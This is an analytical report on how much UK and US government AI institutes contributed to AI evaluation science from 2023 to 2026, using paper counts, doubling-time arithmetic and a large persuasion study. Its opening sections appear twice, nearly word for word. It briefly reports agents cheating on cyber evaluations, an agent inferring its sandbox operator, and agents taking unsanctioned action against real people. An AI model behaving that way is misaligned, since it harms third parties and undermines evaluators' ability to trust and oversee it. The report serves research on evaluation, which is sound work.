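# How much government AI institutes contributed to the growth of AI evaluation science, 2023 to 2026

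## What are the government institutes, and what would it mean for them to have made a difference?

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave. One branch, dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. At the start of 2023 this branch consisted of a few pilot studies. By late 2026 it was a field with its own organisations, software and suppliers. It also had a body of knowledge called evaluation science, which covers the methods, evidence and standards for designing such tests, running them and interpreting the results.

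Governments got involved early, with the UK and the US each announcing an institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Other countries followed, and the institutes and the field grew over the same period. But the companies that build the models had their own reasons to test them, and independent evaluators were also testing them. These included METR, a US nonprofit that measures how well models act on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation known for its tests of deceptive behaviour. So it is unclear how much of the growth depended on the institutes, or even what "depended on" should mean here.

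### What a test looks like

An uplift study is one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 account of the UK institute by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, compares such studies to randomised controlled trials. People who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt potentially harmful tasks with a model's help, and researchers measure whether that help improves their performance. The institute also runs quicker tests, in which it asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically, and deeper ones, in which experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model. It uses all three methods because no single test can establish how dangerous a model is.

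In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools to work through a multi-step task instead of answering a single question. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* reports that early in 2026 the UK institute ran seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for rehearsing attacks, to see how far each model could carry an extended attack. A test like this has four parts. The task is the goal the model receives, here a chain of attack steps. The tools are what it uses to act, typically a command line and any scripts it writes. The sandbox is an isolated set of computers where the model's commands run without affecting real systems. Scoring turns the record of the attempt into a result, such as the number of steps the model completed.

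Each part can fail, and much of evaluation science consists of finding out how. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to let models read and write a lot of text per attempt, because a tight limit hides what the models can do. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. Later that year, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scoring can also be unreliable, since in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone may therefore need to read the transcript before treating a pass as evidence of capability.

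Models have improved quickly on these tests. The AI Security Institute reported that models succeeded at less than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% two years later. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

### From a taskforce to a network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May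 2024, and it now reports more than 100 technical staff.

The US institute sits within NIST, the federal standards agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It still used that name in July 2026, when it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using a third name, which is now the title of NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

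CAISSI, the US body, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the institutes made a large difference, Britain probably paid for most of it. But the US body's standing with American developers may have counted for more than its budget.

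Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and Araujo and colleagues group it with the British and American institutes as a "first wave". An international network began the same year. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network has since dropped "safety institutes" from its title and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's review of 2025. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

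### What the institutes can compel

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute's pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, depends on the goodwill of developers. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, and access resumed after 17 days. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and noted that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models.

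The US institute works the same way. NIST says the institute's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a congressional committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the institute into law.

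The EU AI Office, launched in early 2024, is the exception. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than the other institutes', because it regulates the AI market of the whole European Union. It belongs to the network because it also has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models.

A regulator can create demand for evaluations by requiring them, but the UK and US institutes never had that power. Any contribution they made came from testing models that companies chose to share, paying people, giving away software, or lending official weight to the results. AISI has been careful about lending that weight. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

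### More, earlier, different or better

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and that could be almost any size given the same 16 evaluations. Critics argued when the institute opened that it risked duplicating work that technology companies were already doing, as Eastern Eye recalled in August 2026. If they were right, many of the evaluations produced little information that OpenAI or Anthropic did not already have. Repeating a company's tests still has some value as an independent check, but the number of evaluations does not show how much.

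The institutes could have contributed in four ways. First, they may have added work by running evaluations that nobody else would have run. Any displacement must be subtracted from this total, because a researcher whom an institute hires away from a university stops doing the university's work. Second, they may have accelerated work that others would have done later. Third, they may have changed which work was done by steering effort towards risks that other evaluators would have neglected. The AI Security Institute makes a claim of this sort when it argues that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in assessing risks to national security. Fourth, they may have made the work better. The finding about tight limits on text is an example, since it can improve the tests of anyone who adopts it without increasing the number of tests.

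I don't expect one number to cover all of these, and counting papers or benchmarks would mostly measure the first two.

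## What are the government institutes, and what would it mean for them to have made a difference?

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave. One branch, dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. At the start of 2023 this branch consisted of a few pilot studies. By late 2026 it was a field with its own organisations, software and suppliers. It also had a body of knowledge called evaluation science, which consists of the methods, software, evidence and standards for designing, running and interpreting these tests.

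The UK and the US each announced an institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, early in the field's growth, and other countries followed. The institutes and the field then grew over the same period. But the companies that build the models had their own reasons to test them, and independent evaluators were also testing models. These included METR, a US nonprofit that measures how well models act on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation known for testing models for deceptive behaviour. So it is not obvious how much of the growth depended on the institutes, or even what "depended on" should mean here.

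### What a test looks like

An uplift study is a dangerous-capability evaluation in which people who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt potentially harmful tasks with a model's help. Researchers measure whether the help improves their performance. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 account of the UK institute by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, compares these studies to randomised controlled trials. The institute also puts hundreds of questions to a model and scores the answers automatically, which is quicker, and has experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model for a deeper assessment. It combines these methods because no single test is enough to determine how dangerous a model is.

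In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools to work through a multi-step task instead of answering a single question. Early in 2026, according to its blog, the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for rehearsing attacks, to see how far each model could carry an extended attack. Such a test has four parts. The task is the goal the model receives, here a chain of attack steps. The tools are what the model uses to act, typically a command line and any scripts it writes. The sandbox is an isolated set of computers where the model's commands should take effect without touching anything real. Scoring turns the record of the attempt into a result, such as the number of steps the model completed.

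Each part of an evaluation can fail, and much of evaluation science is finding out how. With the security company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute found that evaluators need to let models process a lot of text per attempt, because a tight limit hides what they can do. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. Later that year, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scoring can also go wrong. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone may have to read the transcript before relying on a pass.

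In tests by the AI Security Institute, models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40% two years later. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

### From a taskforce to a network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of such institutes to April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it announced in November, the month of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and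 the institute now reports more than 100 technical staff.

The US institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It still used that name in July 2026, when it and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. By 12 October, the third name had appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and it now heads the official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

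According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the US institute, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. If the institutes made a large difference, most of the money behind it was probably British, but CAISSI's standing with American developers may have mattered more than its budget.

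Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and Araujo and colleagues group it with the British and American ones as a "first wave". An international network of "AI safety institutes" began the same year. The AI Security Institute (2026) now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

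### What the institutes can compel

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that its pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, and access resumed after 17 days. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee also noted that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models.

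The US institute also depends on developers' consent. NIST describes the institute's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In June 2026 a congressional committee advanced a bill that would establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

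The EU AI Office, launched in early 2024, is the exception. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than the institutes', because it regulates the AI market of the whole European Union. It also has an AI safety unit and treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity, which is why it appears alongside the institutes.

A regulator can create demand for evaluations by requiring them, but the UK and US institutes never had that power. Any contribution they made came from testing models that companies chose to share, paying people, giving away software, or lending official weight to results. AISI has been wary of that last role. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

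### More, earlier, different or better

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. That number measures its output, but its counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which could be almost any size. When the institute opened, critics argued that it risked duplicating work that technology companies were already doing, as Eastern Eye recalled in August 2026. If they were right, developers learned little from many of those evaluations that they did not already know. Repeating a company's evaluation still has some value as an outside check on its results, but the number of evaluations does not show how much.

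Government institutes could have contributed in four ways. First, they may have added evaluations that nobody else would have run. An estimate of this contribution should subtract displaced work, such as the research someone would have done at a university if an institute had not hired them. Second, the institutes may have accelerated work that others would have done in time. Third, they may have steered effort towards risks that other evaluators would have neglected. The AI Security Institute makes a claim of this sort when it argues that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in assessing risks to national security. Fourth, they may have made evaluations better. For example, the finding about tight limits on text can improve the tests of anyone who applies it, without increasing the number of tests. A tally of papers or benchmarks would mostly capture the first two kinds of contribution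 and miss the others.

The answer also depends on whether one imagines history without the institutes alone or without other government action too, since a government can host a summit or pass a law without employing evaluators. On 27 October 2023, before AISI existed, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recorded that ministers had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to have such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published one by December 2025. A frontier safety policy creates demand for evaluations because it commits a developer to test for set capability thresholds and to act if a model reaches them.

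The institutes' work is sometimes hard to separate from other government action. Ilott and Leung wrote that "we secured" the Seoul commitments, and AISI later organised a conference to help companies develop their policies. Still, the fair comparison is a world with the same summits and laws but no state testing bodies. Removing everything governments did would give a larger estimate, but it would measure the effect of the state in general. Removing only AISI is also difficult, because the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes.

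### The arithmetic of acceleration

Of the four forms, acceleration is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the field's yearly output, however one measures it, doubles every T years, so that output at time t is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T). Suppose that without the institutes the curve would have had the same shape but run d years late. Output at time t would then have been N(t − d), which equals N(t) × 2^(−d/T). The institutes' share of output at that date is the fraction that would be missing:

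share = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

If output doubles every year (T = 1) and the institutes brought it forward by six months (d = 0.5), then 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71 and the share is about 29%. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others below.

| Doubling time (T) | Brought forward by 3 months | By 6 months | By 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 year | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 years | 8% | 16% | 29% |

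Records of the field can give us T but not d, because d depends on how the field would have grown without the institutes, which nobody observed. The institutes' estimated share of the growth depends heavily on d. Two people could agree on every documented fact about the field's growth, yet one could put the share at 16% because they think the institutes saved three months, and the other at 50% because they think the institutes saved a year.

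The formula also assumes that the institutes made the field's growth happen earlier but did not change its rate. If they had instead shortened the doubling time from eighteen months to twelve, their share would reach 50% after three years and keep rising. If the field stops growing, the delayed curve catches up after d years and the share falls to zero. A six-month head start would then have no lasting effect on the field's size, although it could matter a great deal if a dangerous model arrives during those six months.

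### Evidence without an experiment

No one can observe how evaluation science would have developed since 2023 without the institutes. Comparing countries that have an institute with countries that don't does not help much, because a few developers sell the same models nearly everywhere and AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A country without an institute therefore gets many of the benefits of one.

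Published accounts of the institutes can be useful, but they don't establish how much difference the institutes made. Araujo and colleagues aimed to describe the institutes' features, functions and critics, not to estimate their effect. In a footnote about the Chinese AI Safety Network, they did say it was unclear whether the listed projects owed anything to the network or were work its members "would have done anyway". Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge AISI "highly effective" based on its outputs: vulnerabilities it found, tools that others adopted, and talent it drew into government. Inferring the institutes' contribution from such outputs requires weaker kinds of evidence, each with its own bias.

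Timing is the most basic test, because the institutes cannot have caused work that predates them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" that emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and they include the Centre for the Governance of AI and the firm Faculty AI, but both had existed for years by then. Timing helps much less with anything that began in late 2023, because the institutes, the first summit and the first safety policies all arrived within a few months.

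Comparing risk areas partly avoids this problem. AISI's early tests focused on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards (whether a model's protections against misuse hold) and effects on society. If evaluations of other risks grew just as fast, general causes such as better models and worried developers would explain most of the growth. Faster growth in the institutes' own areas would not by itself show that the institutes caused it, because they chose risks that many people already considered the most serious.

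Users can say what they would have done without a given tool or contract, but they are guessing, and some depend on the institutes for money or access. Spending records are more reliable, but they show only who received public funds and when, not what the recipients would have worked on otherwise.

Interruptions, such as the 17 days in 2026, come closest to an experiment, because something the institutes normally do stops while the rest of the field continues. But a short gap mainly shows what depends on them from week to week. The field still has the methods they published and the people they trained, so it may have benefited a good deal from the institutes even if the gap barely affects it.

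## How much did evaluation work grow from 2023 to 2026, and who did it?

No one has published a year-by-year count of AI evaluations. The closest substitutes are counts of research papers on AI safety, a wider subject that also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Safety papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999 safety papers.

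*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found the same pattern at ten conferences, where the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva used a language model to classify all 69,290 papers that the conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The study's main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named those communities.

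That eightfold rise overstates the change, because the conferences were growing too. They accepted 10,736 papers in 2023 and 20,160 in 2025. The rise splits into two factors:

8.0 (growth in safety papers) = 1.9 (growth in all papers) × 4.3 (growth in safety's share)

If safety had kept its 2023 share of 1.5%, the number of safety papers would have roughly doubled. Instead the share reached 6.4%.

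These figures give doubling times for the acceleration formula, at least for safety papers as a whole. The number of safety papers doubled about every 8 months, and safety's share doubled about every 11 or 12. If the institutes brought the work forward by six months, they account for about 41% of output under the formula using the first doubling time, and 30% using the second. Both doubling times are averages over a period of uneven growth, since the number of papers grew 3.6-fold in the first year and 2.2-fold in the second.

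The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, just as the institutes were starting work. But authors submitted their ICLR 2024 papers in September 2023, before the UK announced AISI, so AISI cannot have prompted them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 fits the timing better. Silva also links the change in what safety researchers study to the spread of chat models.

Growth was slower under a wider definition of safety. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. Their number grew by 66% over the period, while ETO puts the growth of all American AI research at 35%. British safety articles grew by 119%, less than German (139%), Canadian (137%) or Japanese ones (130%), although these figures include only one full year of AISI's existence.

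### Which of these papers are evaluations?

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six traditions. In benchmarking, researchers give many systems the same test and compare their scores, usually as averages. In the tradition that safety researchers call "evals", they look for the worst a system can do, aiming to provide assurance that it is safe or to explain why it is not. Evals include dangerous-capability evaluation.

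Silva's breakdown suggests that evaluation is a minority of safety research. The three largest categories were interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Another 91 papers evaluated harm and trustworthiness, 14 dealt with scheming and deception, 13 with auditing and third-party evaluation, and 11 with dangerous capabilities. These four smaller categories add up to 129 papers, or 6% of the total, and including red-teaming raises that to 551, or 25%.

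Eleven papers in six years is surprisingly few for a subject that developers and governments treat as urgent. The count is low partly because Silva left out workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many evaluations appear. It also depends on the definition used. One classification that used different instructions and ran into 2026 put 55 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers under dangerous-capability evaluation.

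*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) casts a wider net. Its evaluation headings list 183 papers in all, if none appears twice:

| Type of evaluation | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming of various kinds | 57 |
| General capabilities | 34 |
| Autonomy | 13 |
| Deception | 13 |
| Situational awareness (such as whether a model knows it is in a test) | 11 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) | 9 |
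| Scheming | 7 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 6 |
| Progress towards human-level generality | 5 |
| Hidden messages in a model's output | 5 |
| Self-replication | 3 |
| Other | 20 |

The list shows what evaluators worked on, but it covers a single year and so gives no growth rate.

### How far to trust the counts

Silva checked the classifier by running a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper passed the first screening for safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper, but most screened papers qualified, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the study's authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original classifier on 96.

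The definition of safety affects the totals more than these errors do. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller also counted work on robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, Silva's classifier gave only 27% the same label. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built with another method, following citations from known safety papers. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, most of which its compiler considers not substantive. Totals from different counts therefore can't be combined or compared. The trend is more reliable, because a count that uses one definition throughout has similar errors every year.

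Even if the trend is reliable, some of the growth could be relabelling. A researcher who tested the robustness of image classifiers in 2021 and attacked chatbots in 2025 would appear as a newcomer in Silva's safety category despite having done similar work before. The general growth of AI research also affects every count. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found 14,805 AI preprints for 2022 and 44,832 for 2025, a threefold rise that was not specific to safety.

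Other problems make the counts too low. Developers never publish many of the tests they run, and *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes companies as increasingly keeping research findings internal. Many published tests appear only in reports and blog posts, which conference counts miss. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers more than conferences, drawing on 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources. But it is limited to social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm, so it excludes the joint evaluations by AISI, METR and Apollo.

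### Did the institutes' areas grow fastest?

If the institutes drove the growth, evaluation should have grown faster in the areas they entered, and that growth should have come after they arrived. The table below shows who started early in each area and when governments joined. The last column groups entries from the 2025 review.

| Risk area | Early evaluators | State entry | Papers in the 2025 review |
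|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI research | ARC Evals, now METR, from 2022 | AISI, from late 2023 | 16 (autonomy, self-replication) |
| Scheming | Apollo Research, from 2023 | AISI, by 2025, on sandbagging | 29 (scheming, deception, sandbagging) |
| Cyber | Outside experts working for OpenAI, by March 2023 | AISI, from late 2023 | No separate heading |
| Chemistry and biology | Outside experts working for OpenAI, by March 2023 | AISI, from late 2023 | 6 |
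| Safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic, by 2023 | AISI, from late 2023 | 57 (red-teaming) |
| Persuasion | University researchers, from 2023, and Anthropic | AISI, by 2025 | No separate heading |

The dates for ARC Evals and Apollo come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from 323 documented events. OpenAI's experts examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its first evaluations in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The entry on sandbagging comes from *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, which also mentions a new benchmark for early signs of self-replication.

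The first widely used method is hard to identify in most of these areas because evaluators borrowed from older fields. Cyber evaluators adopted hacking contests from security training, and persuasion researchers adopted survey experiments from political science. METR and Apollo have the clearest claims to having shaped an area from the start.

In every row, someone outside government was working on the problem before the state joined, so the institutes did not create these lines of research. That order is much weaker evidence about whether they accelerated the research. In four of the six areas, AISI arrived within about two years of the early evaluators, when there was still very little work to speed up or displace.

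Paper counts can be misleading, as a comparison of scheming with chemistry and biology shows. The state entered chemistry and biology early, yet the 2025 review lists only 6 papers there, against 29 in the scheming group, where Apollo led. The gap probably exists because chemical and biological results are dangerous to publish and the experiments are expensive to run, while a small team can study deception with ordinary access to a model. The counts therefore don't show that early state involvement held an area back. AISI's free software, which anyone can use, may also have helped the scheming researchers.

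The growth was concentrated in roughly the subjects that the institutes focused on. AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and unaccountable decisions, was outside their main remit. In Silva's data, its share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% from 2020 to 2025, while safety's share multiplied. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact, which were also outside the institutes' main remit, was sparse and declining.

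That pattern would appear whether the institutes steered the field or chose risks that were already attracting research. A better test would count the evaluations in each area every quarter, starting well before government work began there, and look for a change in the growth rate afterwards. Even that test might be inconclusive, because each area has so few papers and only months separate the first private work from the first government work.

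### A large study run by the state: political persuasion

AISI's research on persuasion shows what a state body can do in a field that others started. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. AISI ran the study with the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *Science* published it on 4 December 2025, according to *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025).

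Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to move them towards one of 707 set positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated the statement again afterwards. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

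Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then varied the features that people had feared would make AI persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
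|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in scale but with different later training | +3.50 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, in open models | +2.32 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, in leading commercial models | +0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.43 |

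The reward model was a second AI model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one with the largest predicted shift. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Models persuaded best when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. Combining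 the most effective techniques gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel and did not represent the British population, though weighting the results by age, sex and education barely changed them. A bigger concern is that people might not choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot unless they were paid.

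Someone would probably have asked these questions without AISI. Kobi Hackenburg, the study's joint lead author, and Helen Margetts had written about language models and political microtargeting in 2023, and Anthropic had also published measurements of persuasion. AISI and its parent department supplied staff, money and time on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. These made the study unusually large, which mattered for some of the findings. The effect of personal information, at less than half a point, is too small for a modest experiment to detect, and earlier studies had disagreed about whether it existed. So the state probably contributed a more precise answer, and perhaps an earlier one, to a question researchers were already studying.

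### How much of the work was the state's?

Nobody appears to have measured the share of evaluation research that governments wrote or paid for. The study of AI preprints sorts them into academic, industry and mixed, with no category for government, and could not classify 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025. ETO's list of the ten organisations with the most safety articles includes no AI safety institute, but it does include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. Any count of government research would therefore need to define whether state research bodies are included.

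The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) share of safety papers can be roughly estimated for one conference, NeurIPS 2025. AISI presented ten papers there, according to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), and Silva counts 5,286 papers in the main track. If safety had the same 6.4% share at NeurIPS as across all ten conferences, there were about 340 safety papers, and AISI's ten equal roughly 3% of them. Some of the ten may have been in tracks that Silva excluded, which would lower the figure, while including papers from other governments' institutes would raise it. If all ten were evaluation papers and evaluation made up a quarter of safety research, AISI's share of evaluation papers would be about 12%.

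The government share is much larger when measured by staff. Rough estimates for 2025 put METR at 31 full-time staff, Apollo at 19 and AISI's technical safety staff at 50, so AISI accounted for about half of the combined total at these three specialist evaluators. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff, so its share has probably risen. These figures exclude testers at AI companies and universities, who may outnumber the staff of all three organisations combined.

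The number of people at organisations doing technical safety research doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to about 600, but the number of papers grew far faster. At ICML and ICLR in 2026, about 150 of 954 safety papers had a traceable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth in published safety research therefore seems to have come from ordinary university and company researchers taking up the subject.

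Measured by funding, the state's share falls somewhere in between. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $764 million in grants since the field began. It attributes $159 million to AISI and $74 million to ARIA, another British research agency, with smaller sums from Canada, the US National Science Foundation and Australia. These government sources gave about $309 million in total, or 40%. The $764 million covers all of AI safety and excludes what developers spend on their own testing, so the state's share of evaluation spending could be much lower.

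A proper count would start from evaluations instead of safety papers. It would gather conference papers from every track, preprints, developers' system cards (their reports on the tests run at a model's release), and reports by institutes and nonprofits, all from 2022 onwards. Two people would independently decide whether each item reports or improves a test of an AI model. They would then record its risk area, date, funders and authors' employers, and any government software or model access it relied on.

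The count would also need more than one rule for assigning credit, as the persuasion study shows. Five of the study's ten authors worked at AISI, and two of those five also held posts at Oxford. If the government gets credit for any paper with a government author, it gets credit for the whole study. If each author counts for a tenth, split evenly between their employers, the government's share is 40%. If credit follows funding, it is shared between a government department and the Leverhulme Trust, a private charity that supported one of the lead authors.

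## Would developers' own safety policies have created the demand?

Developers tested for dangerous capabilities before any of them had published a policy requiring it. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI and its outside testers examined how well the model handled cyber operations and whether it could buy certain chemicals. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help. Google DeepMind measured manipulation with a game called Make-me-say, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

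*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described this early work and proposed making it routine. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, test the new model at intervals during the run, and delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. They also recommended that developers write internal policies for running these tests and responding to the results.

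Jade Leung, one of the authors, was then at OpenAI and had helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023. She joined the British government's team that October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and became the institute's chief technology officer the following year. The institute therefore started with ideas and at least one senior person from the developers.

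### How a threshold becomes a schedule of tests

Four months after the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, Anthropic adopted rules of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), effective from 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to replicating itself, or if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks.

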